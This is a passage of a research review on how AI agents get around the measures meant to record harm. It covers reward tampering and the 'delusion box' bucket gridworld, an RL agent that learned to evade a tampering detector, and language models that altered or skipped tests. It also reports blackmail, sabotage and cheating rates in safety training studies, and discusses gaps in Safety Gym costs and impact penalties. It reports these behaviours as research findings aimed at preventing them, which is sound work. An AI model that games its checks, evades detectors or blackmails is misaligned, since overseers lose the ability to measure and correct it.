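The last column is calculated from the overall rates that Gupta and colleagues report. In every model, a request refused in chat was less likely to end in an unsafe call than one that wasn't, though for Command R the difference is small. Refusal may partly carry over from chat to tool use, or some requests may be so plainly harmful that models refuse them in any setting. Command R's low rates are weak evidence of good judgment, because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

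Both studies tested finished models, so they show that a gap exists but not how it arose. They may also overstate the gap a little, because their tool prompts encourage the model to make a call. One study does this by instruction and the other by naming the tool, so some of the drop in refusals comes from the wording of the prompts rather than from the tools.

### Chat training that carried over

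*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports how often models called tools on harmful requests before and after training on plain-text refusals, with no tool calls in the training data. The rate fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, so in these three models, training on text alone also reduced harmful tool calls.

The same recipe caused problems in four other models. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling tools even for harmless requests, Llama-3.2-3B stopped making some harmless calls, and Qwen2.5-7B produced broken, repetitive output. Each model was trained only once, so it's hard to know which of these outcomes is typical.

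Kutasov and colleagues got a larger effect from chat data that showed the assistant reasoning about its values. They started from Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime). Training it on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, but in which the assistant declined to misbehave, lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included this reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

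The researchers then tried a set of conversations in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant, which has no tools, only gives advice. This set matched the best result with 3 million tokens of text, while the examples that resembled the tests took 85 million. The quality of the replies mattered. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%, barely below where it started.

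So whether the training set covers a prompt is a poor guide to whether training will affect behaviour there. The 10,000 examples covered the tests almost exactly but changed little, while the advice covered none of the tests and still affected behaviour on them. Kutasov and colleagues explain this by saying that the advice teaches reasons, which apply in more situations than the actions do. That fits the results, though they also say they cannot fully explain why several of their methods work.

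Training on near-copies of a test also makes the test uninformative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such examples and its blackmail rate dropped to nearly zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on the examples. Anthropic has since tested models in a wider range of simulated deployments and still found concerning behaviour.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that more varied safety training was an effective remedy. Kutasov and colleagues tested a simple form of it. They took chat prompts containing harmful requests and, without changing the requests, added longer system prompts and definitions of tools that the task didn't need. The model then improved faster on the agentic tests. The introduction to their post calls the effect substantial, while the results section calls it small but significant, which better fits an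 experiment about the speed of improvement. The result is consistent with the finding of Rodríguez and colleagues. If the mere presence of tool definitions weakens refusal, a model needs to practise refusing when they are present.

Another remedy in the 2025 study, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that cheating is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to see itself as a cheat. This greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour. However, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them, and found that some misbehaviour remained. The model behaved well on other questions without that prompt, but 11.6% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt was present. *Shallow Beliefs* tested about 56,000 documents instead of a prompt. They presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour, but did not prevent emergent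 misalignment.

### When agentic tasks reward the harm

Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested a related method under that condition in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution of five rules, including one that forbade gaming an evaluation. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on agentic coding tasks that rewarded cheating. They evaluated it on other coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating.

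Without the constitution, the rate of cheating on one set of these tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat. But on single-turn writing tasks, where the prompt reveals an exploitable scoring method, they cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same coding training.

To make the model more likely to follow the rule, the researchers then filled about a quarter of each training step with chat questions, some about not gaming a metric, and rewarded answers that followed the constitution. The model cheated on the coding tasks no less than before. In the same training run, it was learning to follow the rule in conversation and break it in code, much as A2C and Rainbow learned separate routes for watched and unwatched episodes.

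On one of the two coding benchmarks, other language models acting as monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by constitution-trained models than by the original model, apparently because the constitution-trained models cheated on tasks where cheating is harder to spot. This looks a little like harm moving to where it is not measured, but the monitors played no part in training, so the models weren't responding to a penalty for getting caught.

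The experiment used one fairly small model, and every coding environment rewarded cheating, which is harsher than a real training mix. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that the constitution might hold up better if training also rewarded the model for following it in multi-step tasks.

Safety training on agentic tasks seems to last. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained models for safety on ToolEmu, a benchmark of simulated tool use, and found that they kept most of the safety gains through later training for helpfulness. Across all the training setups, safer models were less helpful. Models trained on both goals at once followed the same trade-off, even though their data included responses that were both safe and helpful. The warehouse robot also lost reward when sensors covered the corridor, but its loss was unavoidable because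 no harmless route was as rewarding as the corridor.

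## Costs computed from a sensor the agent can affect

In the absent-supervisor grid, the agent could exploit a gap in coverage but couldn't create one. An agent that can interfere with the sensor that measures harm can create a gap, even for harm the sensor would otherwise have recorded.

### Tomatoes that only look watered

Another grid in the suite by Leike and colleagues is a small garden. The agent waters a tomato plant by walking onto its tile, and at every step each plant has a 3% chance of drying out. The reward at each step is the number of plants that look watered. One tile holds a bucket, and an agent that steps onto it in effect puts the bucket over its head. While the agent stands there, every plant looks watered, although standing there doesn't water them. The hidden performance score counts the plants that are actually watered.

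A designer could write the same task with a constraint that the average number of plants that look dry must be at most b. The recorded cost is the number of plants that look dry, while the true harm is the number that are dry. An agent that stays inside the bucket has a recorded cost of zero, so it meets the limit even when b = 0. A plant that nobody waters has about an even chance of drying within 23 steps (0.97²³ ≈ 0.5) and only about a 5% chance of lasting through a 100-step episode.

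A stricter limit gives the agent more reason to use the bucket. In a garden of ten plants, one dries every three or four steps on average, and the agent needs time to walk to it. Even an agent that waters constantly will often have a dry plant somewhere, so it can meet a limit of zero only by using the bucket.

The warehouse robot moved its harm to a different corridor, whereas in the garden the same plants dry in the same places and only the record changes. An agent with no constraint and no other reason to water would let the plants dry in plain view, and a constrained agent lets them dry while it wears the bucket. This is displacement because the constraint caused the harm to go unrecorded, but the total harm is the same and the designer has lost the evidence of it.

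The 2017 algorithms A2C and Rainbow both learned to use the bucket, earning a high reward but scoring poorly on the hidden measure. Leike and colleagues point to earlier work by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who called this the delusion box problem and showed that any pure reward maximizer is vulnerable to it.

Çağatan and Zhao ran their four language models on a text version of the garden:

| Model | Observed | Hidden | Gap |
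|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 | 7.08 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 | 9.85 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 | 4.00 |

The two scores can differ only when the agent is in the bucket and some plants are dry, so Qwen3-235B-Instruct apparently never used the bucket. It also kept the most plants watered. GPT-5-mini had the largest gap between the two scores and the lowest hidden score.

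Çağatan and Zhao call the gaps of the two GPT models "consistent with exploiting the observation channel", and the evidence supports no stronger claim. The prompts didn't mention the goal or the rewards, so a model may have stepped onto an unexplained cell to find out what it was. No model spent the whole episode in the bucket. Çağatan and Zhao put the highest possible observed score at about 55, but they inferred it from the 2017 study, whose episodes were twice as long. With 50 steps, the maximum is probably closer to half of that, so GPT-5-mini would have collected about half of what was available. Çağatan and Zhao didn't train any model on this grid, so it's unknown whether a language model would learn to stay in the bucket.

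### When any reading could be false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe the general problem by adding one function to a Markov decision process. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. The agent receives only the observed reward

R̂(s) = C_s(R(s))

where C_s is the corruption function for that state. Where the instrument works, C_s returns its input unchanged. In the bucket, it returns the maximum whatever the true reward is. The same function can represent a software bug, a supervisor whom the agent has deceived, or a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. Corruption differs from ordinary noise because the error is the same on every visit, so the agent can't average it away. A cost channel can fail in the same way: a false reading of zero cost has the same effect as a false reading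 of full reward.

No agent can be guaranteed to do well without some assumption about the errors. Everitt and colleagues define an agent's regret as how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the true rewards from the start. They prove that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

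The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which the true reward of every state is 1 − R(s) and the corruption function reverses the change. The agent gets the same readings in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, and over t steps its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t. Suppose that in one world the best policy earns 90 over 100 steps and the worst earns 10. In the mirror world, the first policy earns 10 and the second earns 90. An agent that follows either policy therefore has a regret of 80 in one of the two worlds. The smallest possible worst-case regret is 40, which the agent gets by earning 50 in both.

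To avoid this result, Everitt and colleagues assume that the designer has ensured that the readings are right in some states, such as the laboratory, and that at most q of the other states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common.

Two idealized agents can fail almost completely even when only two of n risky states are corrupt. One maximizes the observed reward, and the other treats each reading as evidence and maximizes the true reward it expects. Both can have an average regret as high as 1 − 1/n, where 1 is the maximum. The first agent fails because it goes wherever the reading is highest, and the second because it lacks the data to work out which readings are false. An ordinary agent learns the reward of a state only by being in that state, so nothing it observes elsewhere can contradict a false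 reading.

### Learning about a state from outside it

As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled reinforcement learning, which lets the agent learn the reward of one state while it is in another. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them gives false readings. An ordinary agent reads 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1), because either reading could be false. If the agent can instead read both rewards from each state and gets (0, 1) both times, the true rewards must be (0, 1), because any other answer would require both states to give false readings.

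The agent can learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that reward from one state known to be reliable, or from more than 2q states when at most q of them give wrong readings, since the majority must then be right. Its average regret then falls to zero over time. Careful human evaluations in the laboratory meet the first condition. Stories about good and bad behaviour can meet the second, because an agent can hear them in many places. Watching what a human does in the current state is less reliable, since the agent sees the human through the same faulty sensors.

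The guarantee covers errors that depend on where the agent is. If a supervisor misjudges the garden in the same way wherever the agent is, all the votes give the same wrong answer.

When an agent has only ordinary readings, Everitt and colleagues suggest that it choose at random among the states whose readings exceed a threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest reading. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the average regret is at most about 0.06. This method works when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Its simple version also requires that the agent can stay in a good state. In the garden, the agent can stand still and keep its readings high only at the bucket, so the simple version would offer no protection.

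### Telling a bucket from a sprinkler

Leike and colleagues raise an objection to their own grid. An agent might have no way of knowing that the bucket only hides the dry plants, rather than watering them all like a sprinkler.

While it is in the bucket, the agent can't know whether the plants are being watered, as they would be by a sprinkler, or only look watered. It can tell once it leaves, because the plants are still watered after 23 steps with a sprinkler, but about half are dry after 23 steps in the bucket. A2C and Rainbow had plenty of chances to observe this in training, because random exploration took them into and out of the bucket. This didn't affect what they learned, because their reward depended on how the plants looked, and the plants looked best from inside the bucket.

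A sceptic could reply that the plants might be watered while the agent is in the bucket and dry out the moment it leaves. That fits every observation, as the mirror world does. Ruling it out requires only a mild assumption, such as that plants dry at the same rate whether or not the agent can see them. So an agent could tell a bucket from a sprinkler if it knew a little about plants and its objective referred to the plants rather than the readings. The objection is right about agents that maximize readings, which is a reason to give them a different objective.

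### Paths from an action to a reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyzes when an agent has an incentive to interfere with its reward. It uses a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and whose nodes include the agent's actions and rewards. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its actions to a reward.

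In the garden, the intended path runs from the action to the plants, then to the observation and the reward. The bucket adds a path that bypasses the plants, running from the action to how the plants appear, then to the observation and the reward. The method is useful to a designer because the absence of a path rules out an incentive, however capable the agent is, although the presence of a path shows only that an incentive is possible.

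Everitt and colleagues distinguish falsifying the reward function's inputs, as the bucket does, from tampering with the function itself, for instance by rewriting the program that computes the reward. A designer can remove the incentive to rewrite the program by having the agent judge its plans with its current reward function. Under a few assumptions, the agent then gains nothing from a later function that gives higher rewards. This doesn't help with the bucket, because an unchanged program still computes a high reward from a false observation.

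One remedy for false observations is a reward function that takes the agent's whole history as input and stops giving reward once the agent has stepped into the bucket. Such a function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. Everitt and colleagues admit that it may be impractical, because a designer who could write it might as well program the policy directly.

Another remedy, which comes from Bill Hibbard, is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the plants. After 23 steps in the bucket, an agent with a good model of the garden would believe that about half the plants had dried, whatever it saw, and its reward would fall accordingly. This works only if the designer's program interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent has a reason to keep track of the plants, such as the chance of seeing them again when it leaves the bucket. The 2019 analysis is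 theoretical, and its remedies still needed testing in practical algorithms.

The choice of cost sensor affects the agent's incentive to tamper with it. If the agent navigates with the same camera that supplies its reward, covering the lens stops it from seeing where it is going. Everitt and colleagues point out that this deterrent disappears when the sensors are separate. A safety cost often comes from a separate instrument, such as the collision sensors on the warehouse floor, which a robot may be able to disable and still do its work.

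### Rating one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, built decoupling into two standard learning algorithms. The agent learns from approval, a supervisor's rating that takes into account all of an action's later consequences, so the agent can choose the highest-rated action without planning ahead. At each step the algorithm draws two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out one, the supervisor rates the other, and the algorithm learns only from the rating.

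Suppose that at each step the agent either waters plants, which deserves a rating of 1, or uses the bucket, which deserves 0, and that using the bucket adds 5 to whatever rating the supervisor gives. If the supervisor rates the action the agent takes, watering gets 1 and the bucket gets 5. Now suppose the agent does each half the time and the supervisor rates a separately drawn action. The bucket then adds 5 half the time, whichever action the supervisor rates, so watering averages 3.5 and the bucket 2.5. The difference is 1, the same as without tampering.

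The general proof follows the same reasoning. It assumes that the agent receives

δ(s,k) + c

where δ(s,k) is the true approval of the rated action k, and c is an error that depends on the state of the world but not on k. In the average update to the policy, c multiplies a term whose average is zero, so the update is the same as it would be with honest ratings. Uesato and colleagues say that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails when an action raises the ratings of that same action in particular, as when an assistant persuades its user to approve of what it has just done.

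*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the simulator in which they tested the method. Ordinary simulators deliver rewards through a channel that the agent can't affect. REALab stores each reward as the distance between two blocks in the simulated room, where the agent can push or throw them. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies all later ones.

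In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door. Behind the door is a large apple worth 10, and collecting it ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reading and the true value ever differed by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
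|---|---|---|
| Standard, rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, rewards from a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

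Q-learning estimates the value of each action, and policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The agent with the secure channel could gain nothing by disturbing the blocks, so its 6% is presumably the rate of accidental disturbance. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient matched that rate.

Most of the improvement over the standard agent came from approval alone. The agent trained with approval looks only one step ahead, so it had no reason to cross the room to reach a block, but it still threw blocks it came across on its way to the apples. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by more than half with both algorithms.

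These comparisons support decoupling, but the approval agents differed from the standard agent partly because they were rated by a network already trained on the true rewards, in effect a supervisor who knew how to do the task. A human supervisor would find the rating harder, because she would have to judge actions that the agent never carried out.

### A detector that the agent learned to evade

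The penalty for detected tampering in REALab is a small experiment in how harm moves to where it is not measured. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to recognize tampering from labelled examples. They then penalized the standard agent according to the network's estimated probability of tampering and ended the episode if that estimate exceeded one half. The network caught every episode with tampering when they tested it on a separate standard agent that had never trained against it.

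The penalized agent, which trained against the detector, learned to evade it. The standard agent moved one block straight to its target position, while the penalized agent spun around between the two blocks and moved each a little at a time. The penalized agent tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

Overall tampering was 84% with the detector and 78% without it, but this increase may be chance, because the standard agents' rates varied by about 20% between training runs. Undetected tampering rose from none to 46% of episodes, which is much too large an increase to be chance. The agent shifted from forms of tampering that the detector covered to forms that it missed.

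The detector did help when the agent had a secure channel and so no incentive to tamper, reducing tampering from 6% to 2%. Uesato and colleagues suggest combining detectors with algorithms that remove the incentive, so that tampering the detector misses goes unrewarded. They also suggest using a detector only to decide whether to deploy a finished agent. An agent that has never trained against the detector has had no chance to learn its gaps.

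### Models that change their own tests

When a language model writes code, the sensor is often a set of tests, and the recorded cost is the number that fail. If the model can edit the tests or the program that scores them, it can lower that cost without fixing the code. The model in Anthropic's 2025 study left the tests unchanged but learned to end the program before they ran, so they measured nothing.

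Çağatan and Zhao note that researchers have found most recent cases of this sort only after training, by probing frontier models that outsiders can't retrain. Such cases show that the behaviour occurs, but rarely which part of the training produced it.

METR, an organization that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, has reported models altering tests or scoring code to get better results. This cheating makes it harder to measure what a model can do, because evaluators have to decide how to score the attempts where the model cheated.

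Evaluators can count cheating attempts as successes to get an upper estimate of the model's ability, or as failures to get a lower one. Both rules apply only to the cheating that evaluators recognize. If the model altered a scorer and nobody noticed, the attempt counts as a success either way, so even the lower estimate could be too high.

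## Harms that are not on the list of hazards

A cost can miss harm even when the agent doesn't tamper with any sensor, because someone has to decide in advance which harms to count. Researchers often compare constrained agents on benchmarks, which are shared sets of simulated tasks. In these benchmarks, the decision is a list of object types, each with a rule for when contact counts.

### How Safety Gym builds a cost

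One such benchmark is OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which Ray and colleagues built to compare constrained learning algorithms. A simulated robot crosses a cluttered floor to reach a goal, press the highlighted button or push a box to a marked spot. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the robot can't memorize a path. Five kinds of element can carry a cost:

| Element | What it is | What counts |
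|---|---|---|
| Hazard | a circle on the floor that the robot can drive through | being inside it |
| Vase | a small movable block that stands for something fragile | touching or moving it |
| Pillar | a large fixed obstacle | touching it |
| Gremlin | an object that moves around by itself | touching it |
| Button | one of several switches | pressing the wrong one |

Whoever sets up a task chooses how many of each element to include and whether each kind carries a cost. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues combined these costs into one, which is 1 in any step where the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. They limited it to an average of 25 per 1,000-step episode.

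Merging the costs leaves a small amount of harm uncounted. A robot inside a hazard already has a cost of 1 for that step, and hitting a vase in the same step adds nothing. The simulator also reports a separate cost for each kind of harm, so a designer could fix this by setting a limit on each.

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms. PPO and TRPO are standard methods that ignore the cost. Their Lagrangian versions adjust a multiplier during training, and constrained policy optimization (CPO) calculates a new penalty from scratch at every update. The figures are averages over 18 environments, as multiples of PPO's result:

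| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian agents came close to the limit but earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's reward. On the four-legged robot, the hardest of the three robots to control, PPO-Lagrangian earned almost nothing.

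Later benchmarks have longer lists. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt Safety Gym with more robots and tasks. They added limits on speed, on leaving a marked area and on the joint angles of a robotic hand, and compared 16 algorithms. They acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't include every form of constraint, and give the example of concerns that arise when people work alongside AI. *CRAX* (2026) uses five types of constraint: obstacles and hazard areas, speed, height, limbs that mustn't touch the ground, and boundaries.

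### A vase that costs nothing to hit

Some of the easier tasks contain an object that the robot can hit for free. Ray and colleagues put one vase in the first-level goal task and one pillar in the first-level push task, and neither carries a cost. Ji and colleagues kept both. The counts below come from three pages of their documentation, Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, Safety-Gymnasium's *Push* and Safety-Gymnasium's *BuildingPush*, the last of which sets the push task on a construction site:

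| Task | Objects with a cost | Objects without one |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, level 1 | 8 hazards | 1 vase |
| Goal, level 2 | 10 hazards, 10 vases | none |
| Push, level 1 | 2 hazards | 1 pillar |
| Push, level 2 | 4 hazards, 4 pillars | none |
| BuildingPush, level 1 | 2 restricted areas | 1 oil drum |
| BuildingPush, level 2 | 4 restricted areas, 4 oil drums | none |

Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example* reproduces the source code, in which level 1 creates its vase with the setting is_constrained turned off and level 2 turns it on. At both levels the robot has a range sensor that detects only vases, so at level 1 it has the information it needs to avoid the vase, but no cost gives it a reason to. If a broken vase does the same harm at both levels, the coverage of that harm is 0 at level 1 and close to 1 at level 2.

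The designers did this openly, and no real vase is at risk. The setting becomes a problem only if someone takes a low cost on these tasks as evidence that a robot avoids objects in general. For example, Ji and colleagues report that on the first-level push task with an ant-shaped robot, seven of eight constrained algorithms finished with an average cost of 0.00. Only the two hazards count toward that cost, so a robot that avoided both hazards but leaned on the pillar for the whole episode would also have scored 0.00. We can't tell from the cost whether the ants touched the pillar. They may well have stayed clear of it, since those seven algorithms earned only 7% to 33% of PPO's reward, and a robot that hardly moves is unlikely to hit much.

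Nobody seems to have published a count of these contacts that add no cost. Ray and colleagues measured reward, cost per episode and cost per step, and Ji and colleagues also report rewards and costs. A researcher could easily get the count by logging the vase's cost, training with a constraint on the hazards alone, and comparing the constrained robot with an unconstrained one.

It isn't obvious whether the comparison would show more contacts with the vase or fewer. Detours around eight hazards might take the robot past the vase more often, and the extra contacts would then be displacement. But a constrained robot may also reach fewer goals and so cover less ground. In the first-level goal task with the simplest robot, TRPO-Lagrangian cut the cost from 1.93 to 0.91 times the limit but earned only 72% of PPO's reward. The researcher should therefore count contacts per goal reached as well as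 per episode. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that optimizers sacrifice whatever is missing from their objective doesn't settle this, because it concerns attributes that compete for scarce resources.

Even for an object on the list, the constraint counts only the contacts that the object's rule covers. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Button*, pressing the correct button switches off all button costs for the next ten steps. Presumably this keeps the robot from being penalized for still touching the button it has just pressed, but hitting a wrong button in that time adds no cost either. A robot that presses 20 correct buttons in an episode has no button costs for about 200 of its 1,000 steps.

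The penalties for vases have a similar gap. Safety-Gymnasium's *FreeGeom* lists three possible penalties: for touching a vase, for making it move fast, and for its distance from where it started. The second-level goal task uses only the first two by default. A robot that shoves a vase across the floor is therefore penalized during the shove, but not for leaving the vase in the wrong place.

An agent can also underestimate a cost because it predicts badly. Some agents plan with a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the outcome of each plan. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes hazards that are missing from the cost from hazards that are listed but that the model underestimates. In both cases the agent may plan a route through the vase and expect no cost. Better predictions would correct the underestimate but would not help with a missing hazard, because an agent that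 predicts the collision perfectly still has no reason to avoid it.

### The box in the corner

The gridworld suite by Leike and colleagues contains a test in which the harm isn't on any list of hazards. A box stands between the agent and its goal, and the agent can push the box but can't pull it. On the shorter route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where the box stays for good. On the longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and could later push it back.

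The box doesn't affect the observed reward, but the hidden performance score subtracts 10 if the box ends up in a corner and 5 if it ends up against a continuous wall. Gallego gives the scores for both routes:

| Route | Observed reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Push the box to the right | 43 | 43 |

The agent gains 2 points by doing harm that the designers value at 10. Any penalty above 2 for the corner would have made it take the longer way, so the designers could easily have prevented the harm if they had thought of it. This is also uncovered harm without displacement, because the task has no constraint.

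Gallego also ran this grid with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which again wrote their own rules. He told them the layout and the moves but not the danger. When they learned from the reward alone, one of the rules was "Never move away from the goal's direction." With both models, the median run scored 45 on the observed reward and 35 on the hidden score. These agents did the task as described and broke none of their stated rules, but they left the box in the corner.

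With Gallego's one-bit warnings, the median run took the longer route with both models, and the rules now correctly warned against entering the box's cell from the north. However, Claude's hidden score fell to 35 when at least 10% of the harmless steps also set off a warning. That is the score of the short route, so the policy looks completely unsafe, although Gallego describes it as partly safe and says it avoids most of the irreversible pushes. Whoever gives the warnings must also already know that a box in a corner is a harm.

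### Penalizing change in general

Leike and colleagues argue that listing every safety constraint is laborious and brittle, and that an agent needs a general heuristic against side effects. One approach is to penalize the agent for the difference between the world as it is and the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. The designer has to choose what to measure and how to weigh it, for instance how many centimetres of box movement are as bad as a one-degree change in room temperature. This choice can change the agent's behaviour completely.

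Two later methods measure what the agent can still do instead of how things look. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) groups them as responses to the problem that a designer doesn't fully know what is safe.

Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalizes the agent for closing off states. Let R(x; y) be 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version gives values in between, and lower ones for longer trips.) If s is the current state and b is the baseline, the state used for comparison, the penalty is

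(1/|S|) · Σ_y max(0, R(b; y) − R(s; y))

where the sum runs over all |S| states. The penalty is the share of states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can't reach any more.

Suppose the box could be in any of four cells, and ignore where the agent stands. At the start, the agent can get the box to all four. Once the box is in the corner, it can't leave that cell, so the penalty is 3/4. After a push to the right, the agent can still get the box to all four, so the penalty is 0. If the designer multiplies the penalty by a weight β, the longer way is better once 0.75β exceeds 2, or β exceeds about 2.7, and the designer doesn't have to specify that boxes in corners are bad.

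Attainable utility preservation, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2020), replaces the states with goals. The designer gives the agent some extra reward functions, which can be random, and the agent learns how well it could do on each. Let Q_i(s,a) be the most reward it could collect on extra goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

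r(s,a) − λ · Σ_i |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)|

Here λ is a fixed weight set by the designer. Suppose there is one extra goal, to have the box one cell to the right, with invented values. If the agent does nothing, it can still get 0.8, since it would need a few more steps to reach the goal. Pushing the box into the corner lowers this value to 0, for a penalty of 0.8λ, and pushing it right raises the value to 1, for a penalty of 0.2λ. If no other step changes these values, the longer route is better when λ is above 2/0.6, or about 3.3. A random goal can work as the extra goal because many goals, even ones unrelated to safety, become harder to reach when something breaks or gets stuck.

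Turner and colleagues also tested the method in SafeLife, a set of larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. Using a single random goal, the agent still completed its task and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss in performance. Weights & Biases' *SafeLife Benchmark Experiments* explains that the side-effect score is the share of existing patterns the agent disrupts, and that it can reach about 5% even for a perfect agent. SafeLife is a fairer test than the small grids, but its score still measures only one kind of damage, which the designers chose.

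### Objections to a general penalty

The penalty depends on the baseline. Leike and colleagues point out that comparing with a world in which the agent never acted goes wrong when that world is bad. Suppose the agent's task is to close a leaking valve, and without the agent the room floods. The agent earns its reward by closing the valve, and then it can cut its penalty by opening the valve again, because a flooded room matches the baseline. The starting state isn't a safe baseline either. If people in the building move things around, an agent penalized for every difference from the start has a reason to stop them.

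Attainable utility preservation and the later versions of relative reachability avoid the valve problem by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the valve is closed, doing nothing leaves it closed, so opening it counts as a change. But this baseline leaves out the delayed effects of earlier actions. If the agent pushes a cart at one step, the cart rolls into a shelf even if the agent does nothing at the next step, so the crash isn't counted as an effect of the agent's actions. To penalize the crash, the method has to predict it at the time of the push.

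Useful changes also get penalized. Ray and colleagues reject reversibility as a definition of safety because it "rules out irreversible good actions as well as bad". Cooking a meal and demolishing a condemned building are both irreversible. Attainable utility preservation also penalizes gains in the agent's ability to reach other goals, because its formula takes the absolute value of the change. In the example above, the push to the right incurs a penalty of 0.2λ although it makes the extra goal easier. Penalizing gains is meant to stop the agent from gathering power it doesn't need, but it also penalizes an agent for fetching a key or buying a tool that its task requires.

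A less discussed objection is that many harms are reversible in this sense. A robot that drives through one of Safety Gym's hazards and out again can still reach every state it could reach before, so relative reachability penalizes this no more than a slight detour. A near-collision on the warehouse floor also leaves everything where it was. Impact penalties can cover some harms that a list misses, but they also miss some of the harms that are easiest to list, so they can't replace the list.

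The designer also has to choose the weights β and λ, which brings back the guesswork that a budget was supposed to remove. She could instead set a limit on the impact measure, but then she would have to decide how much lost reachability is acceptable, and few people have an intuition for that.

### Treating the stated objective as evidence

Inverse reward design, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), starts from how a designer comes to write an objective. She tries it in the situations she has in mind and keeps it if it leads to good behaviour there. So the agent treats the stated objective as evidence about the true one, and applies Bayes' rule:

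P(true | stated) ∝ P(stated | true, training world) · P(true)

The middle term is high when an agent that follows the stated objective in the training world would also do well on the true objective.

Suppose a designer writes an objective for a robot in a warehouse without vases, and the robot later works in a house that has them. The same objective would have worked equally well in the warehouse whatever she thought of vases, so it should leave the robot as uncertain about them as it was before. Say the robot thinks breaking a vase could be worth 0, −1 or −4, with equal probability. A short route that breaks the vase gives a reward of 10, and a longer route around it gives 8. On average, the short route is worth 10 − 5/3, or about 8.3, so a robot that maximizes expected value breaks the vase. A cautious robot compares the worst cases, which are 6 for the short route and 8 for the long one,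 and goes around.

Leike and colleagues call the results on toy problems promising, but want a policy that generalizes well and still lets the agent find near-optimal solutions. A robot that assumes the worst about everything new will also avoid harmless things, such as an unfamiliar kind of rug. It must also represent the vase as a separate feature before it can be uncertain about the vase's value.

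In Safety Gym's first-level goal task, the training world contains a vase, and the designers gave hitting it no cost. Inverse reward design would treat this as evidence that they don't mind if the robot hits the vase, which is correct in this case. If a designer had forgotten the vase, the robot would reach the same conclusion and be wrong. The method therefore works better for harms that were absent when the designer wrote the objective than for harms that were present but overlooked.

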